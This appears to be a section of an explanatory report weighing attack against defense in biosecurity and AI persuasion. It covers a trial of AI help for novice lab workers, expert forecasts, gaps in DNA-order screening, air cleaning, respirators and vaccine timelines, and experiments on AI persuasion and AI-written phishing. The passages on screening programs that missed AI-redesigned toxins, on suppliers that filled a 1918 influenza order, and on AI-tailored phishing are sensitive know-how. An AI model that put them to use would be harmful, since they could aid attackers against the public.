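Researchers can let an AI try to break into a simulated company network, but they can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that even studying how much AI would help someone make one could breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers therefore test people on harmless tasks that need similar skills, or ask experts for forecasts. There is less experimental evidence than in cybersecurity, although the theoretical case that attackers have the advantage is stronger.

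### Why many expect attackers to win

A pathogen makes copies of itself, so the attacker only has to start the process. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a million in 60 days. In that time defenders have to notice the outbreak, work out its cause, make a remedy, and deliver it to people in many places.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that much of the damage from a biological attack will happen before a response can begin, unless that response is extremely fast. He supports work on vaccines, air cleaning and protective equipment, but expects only limited help from them for now and would rely mainly on preventing attacks. He is more hopeful about hacking, where he thinks defense could keep up with enough investment.

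In his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to cause a pandemic on their own. But he doesn't think attackers will have the advantage forever. He wants governments to use restraint to delay the misuse of dangerous knowledge while they build systems that could prevent nearly all infections.

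Bengio and colleagues write that one study suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is a 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes it as five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker:

- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can develop, test and distribute vaccines.
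- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles for whole populations cost billions.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

The fifth favors defenders, because governments and drug companies have more money and better facilities and can work openly. Turner warns that cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode this advantage.

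Some of these asymmetries are weaker than they look. A failed plot can end in arrest, so attackers can't always try again. The cost comparison is between one attack and protection for everyone, which would also work against natural epidemics. Defenders can also act before a release, and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences costs far less than vaccinating a country.

Nor do defenders have to protect everyone. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect R others, then:

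share of transmission to block = 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to block half of all transmission when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5. They have to do this within weeks, which makes the speed of spread the most serious of the four problems.

### A trial with 153 beginners

AI matters to this argument partly because it might let many more people make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease.

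The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. They assigned the other 76 to a group that had only the internet. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

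Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 other people to predict these figures (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Some were specialists in virology or biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

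| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, though the groups were too small for firm comparisons. All three groups expected AI to help, and most people underestimated how hard the tasks are for beginners.

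So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Their more detailed results suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

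The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and a beginner could not easily recognize the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do a task by hand. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell task, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for part of the study. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

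### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in its seventh week. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. AI models have improved since, and people are getting better at using them. A determined group could also connect a model to specialized biological software or laboratory robots, which the participants didn't have. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes experts more efficient.

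Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030.

Scores on written tests are a poor substitute for a new trial. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In the earlier trial, the AI group could use o3, but most of them still could not finish the core tasks. Beginners may now do better in the laboratory, but higher scores on such tests since then don't show that they do.

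Amodei gives a higher estimate of uplift than the trial does. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed that AI might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' interval includes a doubling but ends just short of a tripling. However, the two figures measure different things. In Anthropic's main trial that year, experts graded plans that people wrote, which doesn't test the manual skill that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked.

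### Known weapons and new ones

AI developers distinguish between helping people make weapons that already exist and helping them invent new ones. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The distinction matters to defenders because they can stockpile treatments for a known disease and check DNA orders for its genes, but can do less to prepare for a new one.

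In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because of concerns about known threats. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had crossed the threshold. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

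Amodei's main example of a new threat is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that existing organisms might be unable to break it down, and that it could therefore spread without limit. Amodei thinks AI might help somebody create it sooner, but that this would take a model "far more capable than any we have today". He acknowledges that scientists are very unsure whether anyone can make such organisms and what they would do.

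These are a company's judgments about its own products. Anthropic has published some of its tests, but outsiders can't fully check the judgments because developers withhold certain results that could help an attacker. Amodei says the software that detects and blocks weapons-related answers adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models. He fears competitors will remove theirs to save money, and he doesn't think one company can solve that problem by acting voluntarily. Although he is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, he thinks biological weapons may be one narrow area where global restraint has a chance, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

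A company's safeguards don't cover programs it doesn't control. Some AI tools, trained on biological data, design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and anyone could freely obtain and modify 61.5% of those. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Researchers have used one such tool to design a significantly altered virus, although it infects only bacteria. The tools' designs often fail, so users still need a laboratory to test them.

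The same tools help scientists develop drugs and vaccines. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports the objection that restricting public data could slow scientific progress. A specialist quoted there proposes tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse.

### Repairing a gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI protein-design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. The team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the screening programs used for these checks failed to flag many of the altered versions.

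The team reported its findings in confidence to the makers of the screening programs and helped develop updates before publishing. On average, the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work like the original protein. The study took place entirely on computers, so it didn't establish how many of the altered proteins would be harmful if someone made them.

In this case, attack and repair followed the same pattern as in software. Defenders found the flaw first, kept it quiet and repaired it. They also had an advantage that hospitals lack, because a few makers of screening programs could protect many DNA suppliers at once.

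But an update helps only if suppliers use it. Amodei pointed out in January 2026 that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen their orders. He also cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on AI models, not in place of them.

### Skill, materials and motive

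Skeptics about AI's contribution argue that information was never the main obstacle. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think beginners would still have serious difficulty obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. The trial supports them. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, simplified tasks, yet only 9 of the 153 participants finished the core ones. A real attacker would have to secretly obtain the laboratory and materials, then carry out the whole process.

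The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but all its attempts to cause disease failed before it killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei agrees that a contagious weapon was beyond the cult's abilities, but he thinks AI could remove that barrier by guiding someone through each step and helping to correct mistakes, much as technical support does for computer users.

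Amodei considers motive the best objection to his view. Skilled biologists usually have careers and a lot to lose, so people able to start a plague seldom want to. He fears that AI will give the ability to people who do. Yet disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work, and a disease is likely to infect the person who spreads it and can't easily be aimed at particular victims. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people over several years, and about terrorists who are willing to prepare for a long time.

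A simple calculation shows what is at stake between him and the skeptics:

expected number of capable attackers = people who want to attack × chance that each is able

If 1,000 people in the world wanted to cause a plague and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.1. An uplift of 1.4 times, as in the trial, would raise it to 0.14. If AI gave each person a 1% chance, the expected number would be 10. These figures are invented, but they show that Amodei's fear depends on AI removing most of the barrier for beginners, and the models of mid-2025 didn't come close to doing that in the laboratory.

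### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that would change if AI reached certain abilities, with or without safeguards. The middle column of the table gives the median expert's answers, and the last column converts each to a ten-year risk, assuming the annual risk stays constant.

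| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards, leading models would have to stay closed, meaning that developers don't publish their parameters. The models would also be protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, and major economies would make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

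The individual numbers are shaky and hard to reconcile, since the table gives a lower risk if half of all non-experts can make influenza than if AI merely does well on a test. But even in the influenza case, the median expert put the yearly risk at only 1.25%, which makes sense only if the experts thought that very few people would want to cause an epidemic or that most attempts would fail for other reasons.

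Forecasters have also misjudged AI in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The trial's results, by contrast, fell well short of forecasters' expectations.

If experts stood by their own conditional forecasts, the test result should have moved their median from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about 2028, the median was still 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the group learned how little AI had helped the beginners, its median fell to 0.2%. The group would raise its estimate to 0.7%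 if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

These forecasts offer little support for the claim that defense can replace restraint. The package that brought the forecast risk back near its starting point included a ban on publishing the parameters of leading models. That ban is a form of restraint, and it would have to apply to every developer able to build such a model. DNA screening is a defense, but it works by keeping materials from attackers, as closed models keep knowledge from them. The experts did not compare these measures with widespread air cleaning or faster vaccines, so their answers don't show whether such defenses could replace them.

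The package may also be harder to put in place than the scenario assumed. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If the same gap holds in biology, anyone could download a model about as capable as o3 by the spring of 2026, and no later rule could withdraw the copies. A requirement to keep models closed could still cover later models, including any that help beginners much more than o3 did.

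## Biological defenses: measured effects and costs

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. It is about 15 for measles and was roughly 2.5 for the first strain of Covid-19. To end an epidemic, immunity and precautions have to bring the actual number below 1.

Measures that block transmission in separate ways multiply. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that infected people could cut it by a factor of 3 if they learned at once that they should quarantine, and that simple ways of boosting immunity in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5:

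4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83

If these figures are right, even measles would stop spreading. Buterin doesn't derive them, and he calls his arguments speculative. He also assumes that by 2030 AI would help people install the equipment quickly.

### When measures reach only half of transmission

The factor of 18 requires each measure to work everywhere, including in homes and on buses. If each reaches only half of transmission, cleaner air leaves one half unchanged and cuts the other to a quarter, so 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of the original transmission remains. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.

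| | Reaches all transmission | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 | 1.6 |
| Early detection and quarantine | 3 | 1.5 |
| Immune support | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All three together | 18 | 2.9 |
| R0 of 15 falls to | 0.83 | 5.2 |
| R0 of 2.5 falls to | 0.14 | 0.87 |

Half-installed defenses could therefore stop something like the first strain of Covid-19 but would hardly slow measles. To get an R0 of 15 below 1, each measure would have to reach about 97% of transmission.

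Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures are independent, so that each removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. They may not be. If well-run offices buy all three measures and nobody else buys any, all three act on the same half of transmission. The combined factor is then only 1.9, and an R0 of 2.5 falls to 1.3, so the epidemic still grows.

### Cleaner air

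Buterin's factor of 4 for cleaner air has the most evidence behind it. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells and colleagues compared classrooms with ultraviolet lamps shining above the children's heads to classrooms without them. About 13% of the susceptible children caught measles in the classrooms with lamps, and about 54% in the others. Later trials in New York State and in Southall, west London, found little or no benefit. A common explanation is that the children also infected one another in places the lamps did not reach, such as school buses.

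More recent studies show the same gap between cleaning the air in one place and reducing infections overall. In Lima, researchers piped air from a hospital's tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals when the air was untreated and 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. A study of 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020 found 35% fewer Covid-19 cases in schools that brought in more fresh air, and 48% fewer in those that also filtered it. The study was not randomized, so the schools that improved their air may have been more careful in other ways. In a randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections when ultraviolet lamps were running, a difference that could have been due to chance.

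Conventional germicidal lamps have to point away from people because their light damages skin and eyes. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates either, so it can shine on an occupied room. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, reported that a small dose kills about 90% of exposed microbes, but that nobody had tested how much the light reduces transmission between people. He proposed installing lamps at many sites, switching them on at a random half, and testing the occupants for a year. *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* says such trials are hard because people in a treated building can catch the same disease elsewhere. According to a review for potential funders, *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, the light is probably safe, but researchers still need to study its effects on eyes and the ozone it produces.

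The price of far-UVC lighting has fallen. Esvelt estimated that fixtures cost $10,000–20,000 a year for 100 square meters. Jeff Kaufman's *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* describes a $500 lamp that, in a simulated room of 30 square meters, removes as much virus over its working life as replacing the air 9.8 times an hour. If the room was already losing virus at a rate equal to two air changes an hour, the lamp would cut the amount in the air about sixfold. This makes a factor of 4 plausible for air that people share across a room, but less plausible for two people talking face to face, since the light needs time to work. For this reason, Esvelt thought that lamps alone would probably fail to contain something as contagious as measles.

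### Finding infections early

The nearest real test of Buterin's factor of 3 took place in Slovakia in autumn 2020, when the government tested most of the population for Covid-19 and told infected people and their households to stay home. In the counties that held two rounds of testing, the share of people infected fell by 58% in a week, to a level that Pavelka and colleagues estimated was 70% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly a factor of 3, but Slovakia had other restrictions at the time, and a one-week fall in infections is not the same as a lasting fall in transmission. Buterin has in mind devices that would detect an infection within hours without anyone taking a test. Esvelt expects even the best testing and tracing to fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

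The factor of 1.5 for immune support is a guess. One idea for strengthening general immunity was to give people BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine that seems to prime the immune system against other infections. It didn't help in a trial of nearly 4,000 health workers, where 14.7% of those given BCG and 12.3% of those given a placebo developed symptomatic Covid-19 within six months. Other methods might do better.

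Defenders also need to detect new diseases. A laboratory can test sewage for a virus it already knows, as British scientists did in 2022 when they found poliovirus in London before anyone there was paralyzed. Untargeted, or metagenomic, sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could also detect a virus nobody has seen before. Esvelt would look for any sequence that keeps becoming exponentially more common, because every pandemic has to spread that way. He estimated that sequencing sewage at all 328 US ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network at major airports might cost only tens of millions.

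SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, has published studies of how sensitively sequencing detects viruses in wastewater and indoor air. The studies do not show that health officials would recognize an unfamiliar sequence as a threat and act on it.

### Respirators

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He set out a plan in *The four pillars* that relies on protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical treatments developed after an attack. The protection factor in his comparison of respiratory equipment is the number by which a device divides the particles a person breathes in:

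| Equipment | Price each | Daily cost per person over six months | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered respirator | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | about 10,000 |
| Reusable rubber-type (elastomeric) respirator | $20–80 | 10–50 cents | 100 to over 1,000 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25–50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | under 10 |

He prefers the elastomeric respirator, which lasts for months in use and for more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear respirators that filter air in both directions, each with a protection factor of 100, the combined factor is 10,000.

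These factors assume that people keep the equipment on. Suppose a worker wears a respirator with a factor of 100 for 90% of the time she is exposed:

effective protection = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100) ≈ 9

A powered respirator with a protection factor of 10,000, worn for the same 90% of the time, would cut her exposure about 10-fold. Comfort therefore matters more than filter quality, and Esvelt insists that equipment for essential workers be comfortable and even stylish. He wants powered respirators because, on his rough estimate, a measles patient could expose someone in a small room to 10,000 infectious doses. A respirator with a factor of 100 would let through 100 of those doses unless the patient wore one too.

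Trials of masks in ordinary use have found much smaller effects than the laboratory figures suggest. In a cluster-randomized trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, a campaign raised the share of people wearing masks from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 by a little under 10%. In an American trial, 8.2% of health workers who wore N95s near patients caught influenza per season, compared with 7.2% of those who wore surgical masks, so the better filter gave no measurable advantage. Snyder-Beattie replies that people would take far more care if infection meant almost certain death, which seems likely but can't be tested in a trial.

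He estimates that 12–45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running, and he wants 30 million respirators in storage by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, or less than $17 each. At $50 each, a price he also uses, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5, so his target is possible, but the price would have to fall a lot. Detection would cost up to about $100 million a year more. He told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists could protect all of Norway for $50 million.

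### Vaccines in 100 days

Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they arrive late. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to cut the interval to 100 days.

Esvelt thinks a vaccine in 100 days would still be too slow. The omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it. An attacker who released a virus in several airports at once would give it a head start. Scientists can already design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, so most of the 100 days goes on testing, manufacturing and distribution.

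Physical defenses could slow an outbreak enough for a vaccine to arrive in time on day 100, so vaccines and physical defenses work better together than either does alone. If 1,000 people are infected at the start and infections double every three days, the total would in theory reach a billion by day 60. If cleaner air and respirators lengthen the doubling time to 15 days, about 100,000 people will have been infected when the vaccine arrives.

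### Money and equipment by late 2026

Most of the new money in 2026 went to research. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access for selected developers to GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for the life sciences. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines and is pursuing the 100 Days Mission. OpenAI gave no budget and reported no results. Its longer plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), suggests that AI might help improve respirators and clean-air technology, but commits no money to buying them. The plan also acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, factories and clinics. AI can speed up the search for a drug, but it cannot by itself shorten clinical trials or build stockpiles.

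In October the British government committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab (Engadget, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, but will provide it as credits and access to models rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab will first work on early detection and faster vaccines and treatments, according to a copy of the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (*Great Britain*).

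The US national stockpile didn't hold enough masks for essential workers when Covid-19 arrived. Its managers now give priority to specialized treatments that are hard to buy commercially, as one of them explains in ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), and the government is encouraging states and cities to build their own stockpiles. That priority may be sensible for rare antidotes, but it puts less weight on equipment that works against any airborne disease.

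Other American defenses have shrunk. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* reports that the White House pandemic office is vacant and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has lost about 3,000 people, a quarter of its staff, according to their union. The government has also stopped funding overseas staff who tracked diseases. A White House spokesman denied that the country's capacity had declined and cited American help with an Ebola outbreak in central Africa.

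During that outbreak, health workers in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo lacked even basic protective gear. Direct Relief (2026), a medical charity, announced in June that it was sending the country about 263,000 donated N95s. Very few countries have much more extensive defenses. Snyder-Beattie says Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, built to keep out biological and chemical threats, but these would protect only about 0.2% of the world's population.

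### Attacks designed to get around the defenses

A determined attacker can choose a pathogen that existing medicines don't stop. Soviet scientists made a strain of plague that resisted at least 15 antibiotics, and after four decades of work there is still no vaccine against HIV. Esvelt concludes that an unusually competent extremist could evade publicly known vaccines and drugs, so he doesn't consider any of them a reliable defense.

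Physical barriers are a better answer to the worry about engineered resistance than any new vaccine, provided people already have the equipment. Snyder-Beattie argues that any pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and that the lungs are the hardest route to protect. A filter catches particles by their physical properties, so it works just as well against a disease that nobody has identified.

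People also have to know when to wear respirators. HIV takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, and it spread for decades before doctors noticed it. If an airborne disease behaved like that, nobody would quarantine and few would wear respirators. The factor of 3 in Buterin's calculation would disappear. With the other two measures each reaching half of transmission, an R0 of 2.5 would fall only to 1.3, and the disease would keep spreading. Snyder-Beattie wants detection that gives at least a month's warning before most people are infected. If infections double every three days, that means noticing the disease when about 0.1% of people have had it. Air cleaning also helps because it works whether or not anyone suspects an outbreak.

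Poor countries are hard to cover, but the price of respirators is not the main obstacle. If a tenth of the world's people do essential work, equipping them would cost about $4 billion at $5 each, or $40 billion at $50. Somebody would also have to store the respirators near the people who need them and replace them when they wear out. A rich country that kept its own reproduction number below 1 could stop imported cases from spreading, and so protect itself while leaving other countries exposed.

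Mirror bacteria, a possible form of the mirror life that Amodei fears, are the hardest case for defense because immune systems might not recognize them. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a release being catastrophic is more than 10%, but he wouldn't put it above 80%. The bacteria could persist in soil and dust and infect animals and perhaps plants, so people could be infected by bacteria carried on the wind. He estimates that even if the United States devoted all its antibiotic production to the problem, it could protect only about 10% of its population, and those people would have to take the drugs every day for life.

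Barriers would also work less well against bacteria from soil, because only the person exposed would be wearing a respirator. The combined protection factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and Snyder-Beattie is not confident that this would be enough outdoors. People would also need clean places to eat and sleep. He proposes spending $5–10 million a year to find out whether ordinary people could adapt a building within two weeks to keep out at least 99.9% of the bacteria, perhaps using furnace fans and improvised filters. People might also fill rooms with triethylene glycol vapor, which seems to kill microbes and to be safe to breathe. Both ideas still need testing, and neither would protect crops or forests.

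Buterin says his argument about biological defenses doesn't cover mirror life. The scientists who warned about it in 2024 recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and thought that creating them would not be possible for at least a decade. Researchers would have to give up some projects, including one that had received a grant of about $4 million from the US National Science Foundation, but this would cost far less than sealing the world's buildings. A single laboratory could break an agreement not to create mirror bacteria, however, so countries that joined it would still have reason to buy respirators.

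## Persuasion and deception: experiments on influence and on its countermeasures

An air filter protects people whatever they believe, but no defense against bad arguments works that way, because people have to hear arguments in order to judge them. An attacker may want people to believe something false, distrust what is true, or hand over money. The defender wants them to accept true claims as well as reject false ones.

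This makes the cost ratio harder to define than in cybersecurity or biology. Thieves either get a hospital's records or they don't, but someone who becomes five points more confident in a false claim may never act on it. The two sides also use the same skill, since a chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory could talk others into one, and somebody has to decide which theories are false. And a defender can do harm by making people too suspicious. Researchers often measure judgment as discernment:

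discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose that a warning lowers belief in false claims from 40 to 30 on a 100-point scale and belief in true claims from 70 to 60. Discernment, the difference between the two, is 30 before and after. The warning has only made people more doubtful, which would help an attacker who wanted to spread distrust.

### AI against champion debaters

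*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

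| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching then gave 43 of them another eight hours to study the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coached debaters improved only slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

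The AI's main advantage was the length and speed of its replies. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A website could impose similar limits on its users, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and could talk to thousands of people at once.

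The number of factual claims mattered more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought the persuader had made things up. Thirteen groups are too few to prove what caused the differences, but earlier experiments with 76,977 people point the same way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, and that both also made them less accurate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use either method.

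In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while the computing for an AI conversation of that length probably cost pennies.

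When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An attacker who wants lasting belief would have to keep talking to people, and few would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot unless they were paid. But an attacker who needs a single decision, such as a vote tomorrow or a payment today, loses little when the effect fades.

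### Fraud

Fraud is the easiest kind of deception to put a price on, and there is some evidence that AI makes it cheaper to commit. In a 2024 study, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. About 12% clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each target and 54% for emails from an AI system that researched the targets and wrote to them without help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the comparison between AI and experts is imprecise, and clicking a link doesn't always lead to a loss. Still, tailoring emails this way used to take a criminal hours of work.

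Faked voices and video have also led to large individual losses. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were faked. Reports like this don't show how often such attempts fail.

Defenders can stop a fraud even after the victim believes the lie, by blocking the payment, but they have no comparable checkpoint between a person hearing a political falsehood and believing it. A company can require staff to confirm large transfers by calling a number they already have, which defeats a faked voice however good it is. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims whom criminals trick into sending bank transfers, up to £85,000, which gives the firms a reason to build such checks. The checks also delay honest customers' payments.

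### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and then discuss it with an AI that responded to the specific reasons they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Corrections usually have smaller effects, and many psychologists had thought that facts would almost never persuade committed believers.

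Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later replicated the immediate effect and looked for its cause. In *Just the Facts*, they ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 points out of 100. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or halving the length of the AI's answers made no detectable difference. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

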